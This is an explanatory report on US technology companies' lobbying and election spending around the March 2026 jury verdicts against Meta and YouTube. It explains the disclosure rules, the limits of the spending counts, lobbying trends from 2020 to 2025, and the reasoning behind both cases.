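# Technology companies' spending on political influence after their 2026 court losses

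## How companies pay for political influence in the United States, and what they must disclose

On 21 April 2026 Issue One, an American advocacy group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reported that large technology companies and their trade associations had spent $20 million on federal lobbying from January through March. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026) described that money, along with more than $190 million for election groups, as damage control after two court defeats. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lost a case in New Mexico, and Meta and Google's YouTube lost another in Los Angeles. Both verdicts came in March, when at least two of the three months of lobbying had already passed, so the claim that the losses caused the spending needs testing.

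Influence spending is money a company spends to affect public policy. It includes federal and state lobbying and payments to groups that campaign in elections. Lobbying and election spending fall under separate laws, and different offices disclose them to the public on different schedules.

### The federal lobbying report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies and lobbying firms to file a quarterly lobbying report with Congress. Companies report what they spent on federal lobbying, lobbying firms report what they earned from it, and both list the subjects they lobbied on. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate issue jointly, explains who must file a report and what it must include.

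The duty to register depends on whether anyone involved is legally a lobbyist. A person is a lobbyist if a client pays them, they make more than one lobbying contact for that client, and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of the time they work for that client over any three months. A company that employs a lobbyist must register within 45 days if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in the quarter. An outside lobbying firm registers separately for each client, and its threshold is $3,500 of income from that client.

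A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic message to a "covered official" on a client's behalf about matters such as legislation or regulation. Covered officials include all members of Congress and congressional staff. In the executive branch, they include the president, White House staff, top agency officials, generals and admirals, and lower-level political appointees, but not most career civil servants.

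A registered company must report the cost of its lobbying contacts and of the research, planning and drafting behind them. If its chief executive flies to Washington to see an official, the total includes the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary, even if the executive spends far too little time on lobbying to count as a lobbyist. It also includes the cost of the hours an assistant spent preparing the talking points.

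Reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends. The deadline for the first quarter of 2026 was 20 April, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*, and Issue One published its count the next day. Counts made this quickly can change, as when Issue One revised *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day* (2026) on the day it came out in July 2026. The revision added $740,000 from TikTok's American business, whose filing was not yet on the Senate's website when the count was first published.

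The dollar amount is a good-faith estimate. A filer with less than $5,000 to report ticks a box, and everyone else rounds to the nearest $10,000. Rounding hardly affects the roughly $7.1 million that Meta reported for the quarter, but it could shift the $60,000 reported by a small filer, the trade association NetChoice, by 8 percent.

*When Are Lobbying Expenditures a Good Proxy for Lobbying Activity* compares changes in lobbying spending with changes in the hours that lobbyists worked, and finds a strong correlation overall, though a weaker one for hired firms than for a company's own staff. A rise in a company's total lobbying spending is therefore decent evidence that it lobbied more, but somewhat weaker evidence if the increase went to outside firms.

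### Counting the same dollar twice

A company with its own lobbyists must report everything it spends on lobbying, including the fees it pays to outside firms. Those firms report the same fees as income. If a company spends $1 million on its own staff and pays two firms $200,000 each, its report should show $1.4 million and each firm's report should show $200,000. Adding the three reports together gives $1.8 million, which counts the $400,000 in fees twice.

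This problem came up in Bach's *Income vs Expenses* (2025), a thread on the data forum of OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles the filings. Dan Auble, a senior researcher there, recommended removing the duplicates by filtering on a field in the OpenSecrets data. If a company has no lobbyists of its own and files nothing, the only reports are from the lobbying firms it hires, so adding them up is correct.

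Trade associations, which companies fund to lobby for them jointly, can also cause double counting. A company must ask each association it belongs to what share of its dues pays for lobbying, and include that share in its own total. Issue One's count adds the associations' reports to the companies', so it could count some dues twice. The effect is small. NetChoice and TechNet, the two associations with figures in the April analysis, together reported $430,000, about 2 percent of the $20 million, and part of that came from members outside the count.

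Filers also make the opposite mistake. Roll Call's *Common Filing Errors Obscure Lobby Reports* (2010) reported that Florida Citrus Mutual, a growers' cooperative, ticked the boxes for minimal spending on its own reports while five outside firms reported receiving a total of at least $6.2 million from it. A researcher who used only the client's reports would have missed nearly all of that money.

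Two companies' totals may also cover different kinds of spending. A company may use the definitions in tax law instead of those in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, but its total must then include what it spends on lobbying state and local officials and on urging the public to contact lawmakers. The choice binds the company for a calendar year, so comparing its first quarter of 2026 with its first quarter of 2025 is sound only if it used the same method in both.

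Daily averages of lobbying spending are comparable only if they are calculated over the same kind of days. In autumn 2025, *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms, Its Lobbying Operations Continue Unabated* (Minkin, 2025), an earlier Issue One analysis, put seven technology companies' lobbying at nearly $400,000 a day, counting only days when Congress was in session. The April 2026 analysis counted every calendar day and put a larger group's lobbying at about $226,000 a day. The later figure was lower because it included more days, not because spending had collapsed.

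Nobody audits most of these disclosures in advance. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate can review reports and ask for corrections, but only the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia can enforce the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Violations carry civil fines of up to $200,000 and, if corrupt, up to five years in prison. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the prosecutors had received 3,566 referrals for missing quarterly reports from 2015 through 2024, and that about 63 percent were still pending in December 2024. Large companies with compliance departments are probably not the main offenders, but the backlog suggests that a filer who ignores the rules faces little immediate risk.

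### What the reports leave out

A company's federal lobbying report leaves out state lobbying unless the company chooses the tax-law method. States keep their own registers under their own rules, and there is no national total. This leaves a serious gap in the record of technology companies' lobbying, because state legislatures have passed much of the law on AI and children's use of social media.

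Lobbying reports also leave out most spending on advertising. The Clerk of the House gives the example of a corporation that wants a bypass built and hires one firm to help write its lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The corporation must report the cost of the plan but not the media fees, which may be many times larger.

Grants to think tanks, universities and charities do not count as lobbying unless they pay for lobbying work. Tech Oversight, which campaigns for tighter regulation of the industry, warns that the totals in its *Lobbying Tracker* (2026) omit this money. It estimates that such grants and the companies' litigation spending together come to hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers usually have to find the grants in annual tax returns, long after the money has moved. Issue One used these returns to identify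 three nonprofits whose technology funding had received little notice. One was Patriot Voices, a group founded by former senator Rick Santorum and his wife. It has opposed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to make social media platforms safer for minors.

Some advisers do not register as lobbyists. In another of the Clerk's examples, two lawyers at the same firm work for one client. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and talks to officials, while the other spends 25 percent and talks to none. Neither meets the definition of a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, however much it earns from the work. Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, worked at firms with large lobbying practices and advised their clients for about a decade after he left Congress, but registered as a lobbyist only in 2016.

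Lobbying reports do not show how much was spent on each bill, which is their worst omission for judging what the verdicts changed. Each report must name the specific issues and bills, the lobbyists, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, but it gives only one sum for all of this work. In the thread that Bach started, Auble wrote that nobody can calculate an accurate figure for spending on any single issue, because most reports list several and do not divide the money among them. A report may show that a company lobbied on child safety, taxes and chip exports in the same quarter, but not whether child safety took a tenth of the budget or most of it. The sum is not split by date either, so whatever a company spent in the last days of March 2026, after a verdict, is combined with its spending in January.

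### Super PACs and dark-money groups

Federal law forbids corporations to give money from their own funds to candidates for Congress or the presidency. Two 2010 court rulings allow them to pay for campaigning that is formally independent of the candidates. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not stop corporations from spending independently on elections. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington extended this reasoning to donors. It concluded that if independent spending does not corrupt candidates, the government has no good reason to cap donations to groups that only spend independently.

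The result was the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that such money can decide who can run a viable campaign, and that successful candidates remember who paid. The Center has a stake in the dispute because it wants to overturn the legal framework that allows this spending. The Supreme Court's majority saw political spending as a form of speech, and trusted voters to judge it if they could see where the money came from.

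A super PAC must name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year in its reports to the Federal Election Commission, but how soon a donation becomes public depends on the calendar. In an election year, the super PAC files monthly or quarterly, with further reports around the vote. In a year without a federal election, it may file only twice, so a gift made in early July can go undisclosed until the end of January. Donations made after 14 October 2026 did not have to appear until 3 December, a month after the midterm elections. The regular reports available on 21 April 2026 ran only to the end of March, so if a company responded to the verdicts with a large gift in April, Issue One could not have found it there.

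Dark-money groups spend on politics without having to name their donors. Many are "social welfare" nonprofits under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which may take part in elections as long as that is not their main purpose. The public versions of their annual tax returns leave out donors' names. When a dark-money group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report names the group but usually not the group's donors.

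Lobbyists and their employers file a separate report twice a year on their contributions to federal candidates and parties. *Conflating Lobbying and PACs* argues that lobbying and campaign giving are distinct activities, because a campaign contribution is an election activity whoever makes it, and the organisations that lobby overlap surprisingly little with those that spend on campaigns. The $20 million and the $190 million in Issue One's analysis may therefore come from different companies with different aims, and may have different causes.

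### Issue One

Issue One took its present form in 2014, when two groups that worked on campaign finance, Fund for the Republic and Americans for Campaign Reform, merged. It gives both 2013 and 2014 as its founding year. It is a public charity best known for its councils, which include former officials of both parties. More than 200 former members of Congress belong to its ReFormers Caucus. Dick Gephardt, a former Democratic House majority leader, and Kerry Healey, a former Republican lieutenant governor of Massachusetts, chair its Council for Responsible Social Media.

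Foundations and major donors supplied $6.6 million of Issue One's $6.9 million revenue in the year to June 2025, down from $14.5 million the year before, according to its *Financial Statements* (2026). Its *Impact Report* (2024) lists among those who gave $100,000 or more the Hewlett and Packard foundations, which both grew out of an older technology fortune, and Reset Tech Action and Project Liberty, which work to change social media. Fairplay, a child-safety group, gave between $10,000 and $99,999. Issue One opposes secret money, but the report also lists five anonymous donors of $10,000 or more. An older list, *Patriots Circle Members and Supporters*, includes the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a liberal group that does not name its own donors.

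Critics on the right doubt that Issue One is bipartisan. InfluenceWatch's *Issue One*, a profile from a conservative research group, notes that the Democracy Alliance, a network of wealthy liberal donors, has recommended Issue One to its members. That is some evidence of who funds the work, but Issue One's councils do include Republicans, and it has also received money from Stand Together, the philanthropic network of the conservative industrialist Charles Koch.

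Issue One's position on technology matters more for the April 2026 report. The group has campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act since 2022, as it recounts in *Unflinching Hope*, and takes some credit for the Senate's 91–3 vote to pass the bill in 2024. When the bill died in the House, Issue One blamed lobbying by the technology companies. It has since endorsed two bills on AI and young people, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act. It also wants Congress to narrow Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

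Issue One therefore opposes the companies whose spending it counts, and the claim that they are spending heavily because juries have found them liable helps its case in Congress. Anyone can check its lobbying totals against the public filings. But the filings don't include the companies' reasons for spending, so they can't be used to check Issue One's explanation, which it repeated in *Paying for Power* (2026).

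## Technology lobbying from 2020 to 2025

If the March 2026 verdicts drove up lobbying, spending after them should stand out from earlier years. Meta's federal lobbying spending had already grown from $19.7 million in 2020 to $26.3 million in 2025, with most of the increase in 2024, while Microsoft's had barely changed. Nvidia, a leading designer of AI chips, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic had each gone from spending little or nothing to roughly $3 million to $5 million in 2025.

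### Yearly totals

The totals below are in millions of dollars. The press counts for 2020 and 2021 come from The Washington Times (2022) and Bloomberg's *Google Lobbying Soars in Washington as Antitrust Scrutiny Grows* (2022). Those for 2022 to 2024 come from Axios' *2023 tech lobbying in review* (2024) and *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Google's 2025 figure comes from Bloomberg, as cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Issue One published its own counts in *Social Media Platforms Assemble Influence Army in D.C.* (2024), *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration After Spending Record Sums* (Minkin, 2025) and *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Anthropic's totals for 2024 and 2025 are sums of its quarterly filings, which the website Legilist republishes.

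| Company | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.7 | over 20 | 19 | 19.3 | 24.4 | 26.3 |
| Google, press counts | 7.5 | 9.6 | 11 | 12.0 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet, Issue One | – | – | – | 14.3 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| Microsoft, press counts | 9.4 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 9.5 | – |
| Microsoft, Issue One | – | – | – | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| ByteDance | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
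| Nvidia | – | – | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| OpenAI | – | – | – | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | – | – | – | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

A dash means that the source gives no figure or that the company had not begun to lobby. ByteDance's totals for 2020 and 2022 and Nvidia's total for 2023 are calculated from published figures. Nvidia's total also includes December 2022.

Issue One's totals for Alphabet, the parent of Google and YouTube, are $2 million to $4 million higher than the press counts, probably because Issue One includes more of Alphabet's subsidiaries, which file separately. For Microsoft, one count shows spending rising in 2024 and the other shows it falling. Axios put 2022 spending by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, at $2.8 million, while Issue One's figures imply $5.3 million. The higher number is more likely to be right, because Issue One describes 2022 as a record year for ByteDance,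 which had spent $4.7 million in 2021.

The growth in Google's lobbying spending since 2020 starts from an unusually low base. Its disclosed spending fell from $21.2 million in 2018 to $7.5 million in 2020. Google dropped 12 outside firms in that period, but they had cost it only $1.8 million in 2018, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Google 'Shell Game' Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View*. In early 2020 Google also moved its in-house lobbyists into a new subsidiary. No one remaining at the main company spent at least 20 percent of their time on lobbying, so the main company stopped registering to lobby, and Google stopped disclosing the cost of its executives' lobbying.

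The Tech Transparency Project calculates that one week of lobbying by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have added at least $4.3 million to the 2022 total. Google attributed the drop partly to a reorganisation and the pandemic, and said the subsidiary fully complies with the law. William Luneburg, a law professor who co-edited a manual on lobbying law, disagrees, arguing that the subsidiary lobbies for Google and that the two should report together.

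### Why the published tallies are hard to compare

Issue One put federal lobbying by eight companies at $71 million in 2025, though the companies it counts change from one report to the next. Meta spent $26.29 million of that total, 8 percent more than in 2024 and the most since it first hired federal lobbyists in 2009. Nvidia spent $4.95 million, nearly eight times its 2024 total, and OpenAI spent $2.99 million, up about 70 percent.

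| Period | Companies in Issue One's count | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta, ByteDance, X, Snap, Discord | $30 million |
| 2024 | Meta, ByteDance, X, Snap, Alphabet, Microsoft | $61.5 million |
| January to September 2025 | The 2024 companies and OpenAI | $50 million |
| 2025 | The 2024 companies, OpenAI and Nvidia | $71 million |

Lobbying spending by the six companies in the 2024 count rose by only 2 or 3 percent in 2025, to about $63 million. Spending by all eight companies in the 2025 count rose by about 11 percent, and Nvidia and OpenAI accounted for four-fifths of the net increase. The headline totals show a larger rise of 15 percent because they compare six companies in 2024 with eight in 2025. The 2025 count omits some large spenders. Amazon spent $17.89 million that year, more than any company on the list except Meta, and Anthropic spent slightly more than OpenAI.

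A similar problem affects Axios' report that technology lobbying rose 26 percent, from $68 million in 2023 to $85.6 million in 2024. The 2023 total matches the combined spending of Meta, Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft. The 2024 total matches only if it also includes ByteDance, Snap, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Spending by all nine companies rose about 9 percent between the two years.

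Munis (2026) reports in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* that large technology companies' lobbying spending has nearly doubled since 2020. Meta, Google, Microsoft and ByteDance together increased their spending by about half, from $39 million in 2020 to between $58 million and $61 million in 2025, depending on which Google figure is used. The total comes close to doubling only if Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are included.

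### Antitrust cases

Legal trouble has set off technology lobbying before. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, began investigating whether Google was an illegal monopoly. The Tech Transparency Project found that Google hired 12 new lobbying firms within days of the news. The timing makes this much better evidence of a reaction than a rise in a quarterly lobbying total would be.

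At the end of 2020, federal and state authorities brought several antitrust suits against Google and Facebook (now Meta). Google's lobbying spending rose 27.5 percent in 2021, which Bloomberg linked to those suits and to new bills in Congress, including one to stop large platforms from favouring their own products. Facebook's spending grew fastest before the suits. It rose 32 percent in 2019, to $16.7 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending in 2019 Reached Second Highest Point of Decade* (2020).

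Google's later court defeats had a less obvious effect on its lobbying. One federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and another in April 2025 that it had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market. Google's lobbying spending hardly changed in 2024 and rose by 8 to 12 percent in 2025, depending on the count. Meta won its case against the FTC in November 2025, yet its lobbying spending rose from $5.8 million in the third quarter to $6.5 million in the fourth. The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

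These cases give little support to the idea that companies lobby more whenever they lose in court, but they are an imperfect guide to 2026. Google could appeal its antitrust defeats, while a company facing many similar injury suits also has a strong reason to ask Congress for protection from them.

### TikTok and children's safety

ByteDance has lobbied against restrictions on TikTok since at least 2020, when the annual defence bill included a ban on using the app on government devices. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. ByteDance's lobbying spending rose from $1.3 million in the last quarter of 2023 to $2.7 million in the first quarter of 2024, while Meta's rose from $4.7 million to $7.6 million, according to Axios' *Tech flooded the zone in Q1 lobbying* (2024).

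That was Meta's most expensive quarter of lobbying up to then, two years before the verdicts. Meta stood to gain from a ban on its rival TikTok, but Congress was also considering new rules on how platforms handle users' content. *Meta Spends Record Lobbying Sum Amid TikTok Ban Debate* (Moore, 2025) reports that Meta's lobbying helped to block those rules at the end of the year.

The pressure on ByteDance eased in 2025. President Trump repeatedly delayed the deadline for the sale and then brokered a deal with a group of investors that included the American software company Oracle. ByteDance's lobbying fell by about 20 percent that year, to $8.3 million.

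Technology companies also lobbied on children's safety and their own legal liability well before the verdicts. Tech Monitor found that Facebook, Google and Microsoft lobbied on the EARN IT Act in 2020. The bill would have required platforms to follow set practices against child sexual abuse material to keep their protection under Section 230. That year Trump also demanded that the defence bill repeal Section 230. Facebook had supported some changes to Section 230, so the companies did not necessarily all oppose the EARN IT Act.

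By 2023 the main bill was the Kids Online Safety Act. TechNet, whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Snap, lobbied on it that year and increased its total lobbying spending by 65 percent, to more than $3 million. At the end of 2025, Meta was still lobbying on children's online safety, and Google was lobbying on at least a dozen bills about that subject or AI.

### AI chips and state AI laws

Nvidia's increase is easier to connect to one issue. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced broad new limits on exports of AI chips, and Nvidia publicly attacked them. The company had traditionally spent little on direct lobbying (Fortune, 2025). According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (2025), it spent close to $1 million in the first quarter of 2025, compared with $80,000 to each of two outside firms a year earlier.

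Nvidia also lobbied while Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them in China and other countries under arms embargoes. Lawmakers left the measure out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described the omission as a major victory for the company.

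AI companies also had an interest in preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that provided for a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so the companies still had reason to seek a federal statute. Issue One nevertheless calls the order a moratorium and counts it among the industry's biggest wins.

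### When the AI developers began to lobby

Anthropic hired two outside lobbying firms in January 2023 and paid them $280,000 that year, according to *Anthropic adds first in-house lobbyist* (Oprysko, 2024). Rachel Appleton, an Anthropic employee and former Senate Judiciary Committee lawyer, registered as a lobbyist on 19 March 2024. Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) describes the subject of her work only as AI policy. OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023, a year after it released ChatGPT, and spent $260,000 on lobbying by the end of 2023.

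Anthropic's lobbying grew faster in 2025. It spent $360,000 in the first quarter, $920,000 in the second, more than $1 million in the third and $840,000 in the fourth. Together, the two developers spent $6.1 million in 2025, less than Meta spent in the fourth quarter alone.

For that quarter, OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists $890,000 in spending and four lobbyists. They contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments about AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. The report lists no bills and has no reference to children's safety, although these broad subjects could include it.

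Many other organisations lobby on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. Their clients included opponents of the AI companies, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection and paid lobbyists more than $1 million.

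Bloomberg Government found these fees by searching lobbying firms' reports for terms such as "chatbot", "robotics" and "self-driving". If a report covered AI and other subjects, the count could include fees for all of them, which would overstate spending on AI. The total also leaves out companies' in-house lobbying, so it understates AI lobbying as a whole. Adding the $130 million to the companies' own totals would count some fees twice.

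### Record spending before the verdicts

The technology industry spent a record $109 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026). It was the first year above $100 million in Bloomberg's count. However, Tech Monitor found that a different group of 15 companies, including Intel, IBM and Oracle, had already spent $99 million in 2019. These totals are not adjusted for inflation, so new records are easier to set.

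Google's disclosed lobbying spending in 2025 was still well below its 2018 peak, even by Issue One's higher count. Meta, the other company that lost in March 2026, set annual records in 2024 and 2025, and in 2025 it spent more on federal lobbying than any other company.

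## March 2026: the jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube

The "major lawsuit losses" in the title of Issue One's April report were two jury verdicts. On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million. The next day, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a woman the court identified only as K.G.M.

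| | New Mexico v. Meta | K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | The state's attorney general | One user, aged 20 at the time of the verdict |
| Claims | Misleading statements and "unconscionable" trade practices | Negligence and failure to warn |
| Meta's share | $375 million | $4.2 million |
| YouTube's share | Not a defendant | $1.8 million |

### New Mexico v. Meta

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023 after an undercover investigation. State agents opened social media accounts posing as children, then recorded the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded. Some of the invented children were 14 or younger, and the state said Meta's platforms had directed explicit material to them, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Hit With $375 Million Verdict in New Mexico Child Safety Case*. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2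 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* reports that Meta failed to disable another decoy account, which belonged to a fictional mother who offered her 13-year-old daughter for trafficking.

Decoy accounts can show that a danger exists and how a company handles it, but not how often real children encounter it. Meta's own documents gave a better indication of that. Judge Bryan Biedscheid cites several of them in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which draws on the jury trial and a later phase without a jury. In a June 2019 document, Meta staff reported that 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In an October 2020 chat, an employee blamed the "People You May Know" feature for 80 percent of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.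 Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the jury that the product was very good at connecting people with their interests, including adults interested in little girls.

New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act required the state to prove more than harm to children. The state alleged that Meta had made false or misleading statements about safety and engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children's inexperience. Jurors considered specific statements by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, and Meta's global head of safety, Antigone Davis. They also had a checklist of things the state accused Meta of hiding, such as its trouble keeping out children under 13 and the amount of content about teen suicide, according to Lee (2026), in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*.

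Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, argued that the company disclosed the risks and worked to remove harmful material, though some got through. He also told the jury that the state had not produced one teenager who chose Instagram because of a false belief about its dangers, according to KRMG's *Jury begins deliberations in landmark New Mexico trial over children's safety risks* (2026).

Huff's point about the missing teenager was directly relevant to the penalty, because Biedscheid instructed the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. No record contains that number. The state mainly proposed counting all of Meta's estimated 208,700 monthly users under 18 in New Mexico once for each type of violation, at the legal maximum of $5,000. Huff called the result "a shocking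 number". The state also offered the jury a smaller calculation, based on 21 percent of teenage users.

| | Teenagers | Violations for each | Penalty per violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State's main request | 208,700 | 2 | $5,000 | $2.087 billion |
| Jury's verdict | 37,500 | 2 | $5,000 | $375 million |

The jury's figure of 37,500 teenagers, reported in KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026), was about 18 percent of the state's estimate. One juror told the Associated Press that the number was a compromise (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The jury imposed the maximum penalty for each violation but accepted less than a fifth of the violations the state had alleged, so the $375 million is a poor guide to how many children Meta harmed.

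Meta said it would appeal and that it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers online. *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg's social media products are harmful for children* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the $375 million penalty equals about 16 hours of revenue. But the penalty was 14 times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

The verdict also led to a second phase, in which Biedscheid would decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance. A public nuisance is conduct that harms the community, and a court that finds one can order the defendant to change its conduct as well as pay. Jurors learned about the second phase only as they began to deliberate, according to the legal news service MLex. For Meta, an order to redesign Instagram for teenagers could matter more than the fine.

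### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

K.G.M., from Chico, California, said she started using YouTube at six. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she joined Instagram at nine, while *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million in social media addiction trial* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that she was 11. Both ages are below Meta's minimum of 13. She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check the "likes" on her posts. She also testified that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing fixation on supposed flaws in her appearance, as she compared herself with others and used beauty filters. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

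Her lawyers blamed features that kept her on the apps, including endless feeds, autoplaying videos and constant notifications. To show that Meta wanted young users, they presented an internal document that read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps. Zuckerberg answered that the safety of young users had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. That is a weak reply to a claim of addiction, since people often continue habits that make them unhappy.

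Jurors answered "yes" to all seven questions about each company, according to the filed copies of Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). The first two questions covered negligence: whether the company was careless in designing or operating its platform, and whether this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five covered failure to warn. Two asked whether the company knew or should have known that its platform was dangerous to minors, and that users would not realise it. The rest asked whether it failed to warn users adequately, whether a reasonable company would have warned them, and whether the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm.

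Huamani and Ortutay report that the jury determined the companies knew of the danger, but the forms allowed jurors to answer yes if the companies only "should have known" of it. On a separate form, however, jurors found that K.G.M. had proved by clear and convincing evidence, a harder standard to meet, that both companies acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". That finding allowed the jury to add punitive damages.

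The two sides disagreed most about what had caused her illness. Meta and Google pointed to emotional and physical abuse at home that appeared in her medical records, and Meta said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Google said she had watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, for about a minute a day on average since it launched in 2020. That figure supports Google's defense of Shorts, but K.G.M. had also blamed autoplay on YouTube, which she had used since long before 2020.

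The "substantial factor" test made causation easier to prove because jurors did not have to find that the platforms were the only or main cause of K.G.M.'s problems. Ten of the 12 jurors sided with her, one more than the law required.

The jurors set the plaintiff's compensation at $3 million and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. Punitive damages added another $3 million, with $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube. Meta's total of $4.2 million was less than the $7.1 million it reported spending on federal lobbying in the same quarter.

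Both companies rejected the verdict. Meta said that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This is probably true, but the jury could accept it and still find that Instagram was a substantial factor in one person's illness. Google said the case misunderstood YouTube, "which is a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site". The distinction may help Google with the public, but it does not rebut the verdict, because jurors had to judge how YouTube was designed and operated, whatever kind of service it is.

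### How the cases got past Section 230

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else has posted. New Mexico courts apply a three-part test taken from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A company has immunity if it provides an online service, if the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and if somebody else supplied the information at issue. Meta provides an online service, so a plaintiff can overcome its immunity only if one of the other two conditions is not met.

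Whether Section 230 blocks a suit depends largely on which duty the company is accused of breaking. It blocks suits over a failure to take down a harmful post, because that is a publisher's duty. The duties not to deceive customers and to make products reasonably safe also apply to businesses that publish nothing, so Section 230 is less likely to block suits over them.

New Mexico relied on both of those duties. Its complaint targeted Meta's own statements and the design of its platforms, and deliberately avoided suing the company as a publisher, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The claims about statements were legally safer, because Zuckerberg's public assurances are not a user's post. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) drew a similar line in a suit that other states had brought against Meta. It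 held that Meta's alleged campaign of deception fitted readily within the states' consumer laws, but that Section 230 still significantly limited the case.

The Los Angeles jury had no deception claim to decide, so the case depended on design. Judge Carolyn Kuhl first let claims of this kind go ahead in October 2023. In July 2024 she ruled that Section 230 protected some features, so the plaintiffs could not base their claims on them. This narrowed the case that reached the jury, and jurors were told to disregard the content of the posts and videos that K.G.M. saw.

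Kuhl explained her reasoning again in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), after Meta, Google and ByteDance asked her to end the case before trial. Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to watch other people's content. Kuhl answered that a feature can itself do harm by driving a user to keep watching, even if the content does harm too. She relied on a California appeals decision that a claim's dependence on someone else's content is not enough to give a company immunity.

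Meta also invoked the First Amendment, citing *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about platforms' right to decide how they present other people's posts. Kuhl reasoned that endless scroll differs from a publisher's choice of what to include in a compilation because it affects how people use the platform regardless of what they see. She left the jury to decide, as a question of fact, whether the features or the content had harmed K.G.M. When she refused the companies a new trial in June 2026, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content", according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

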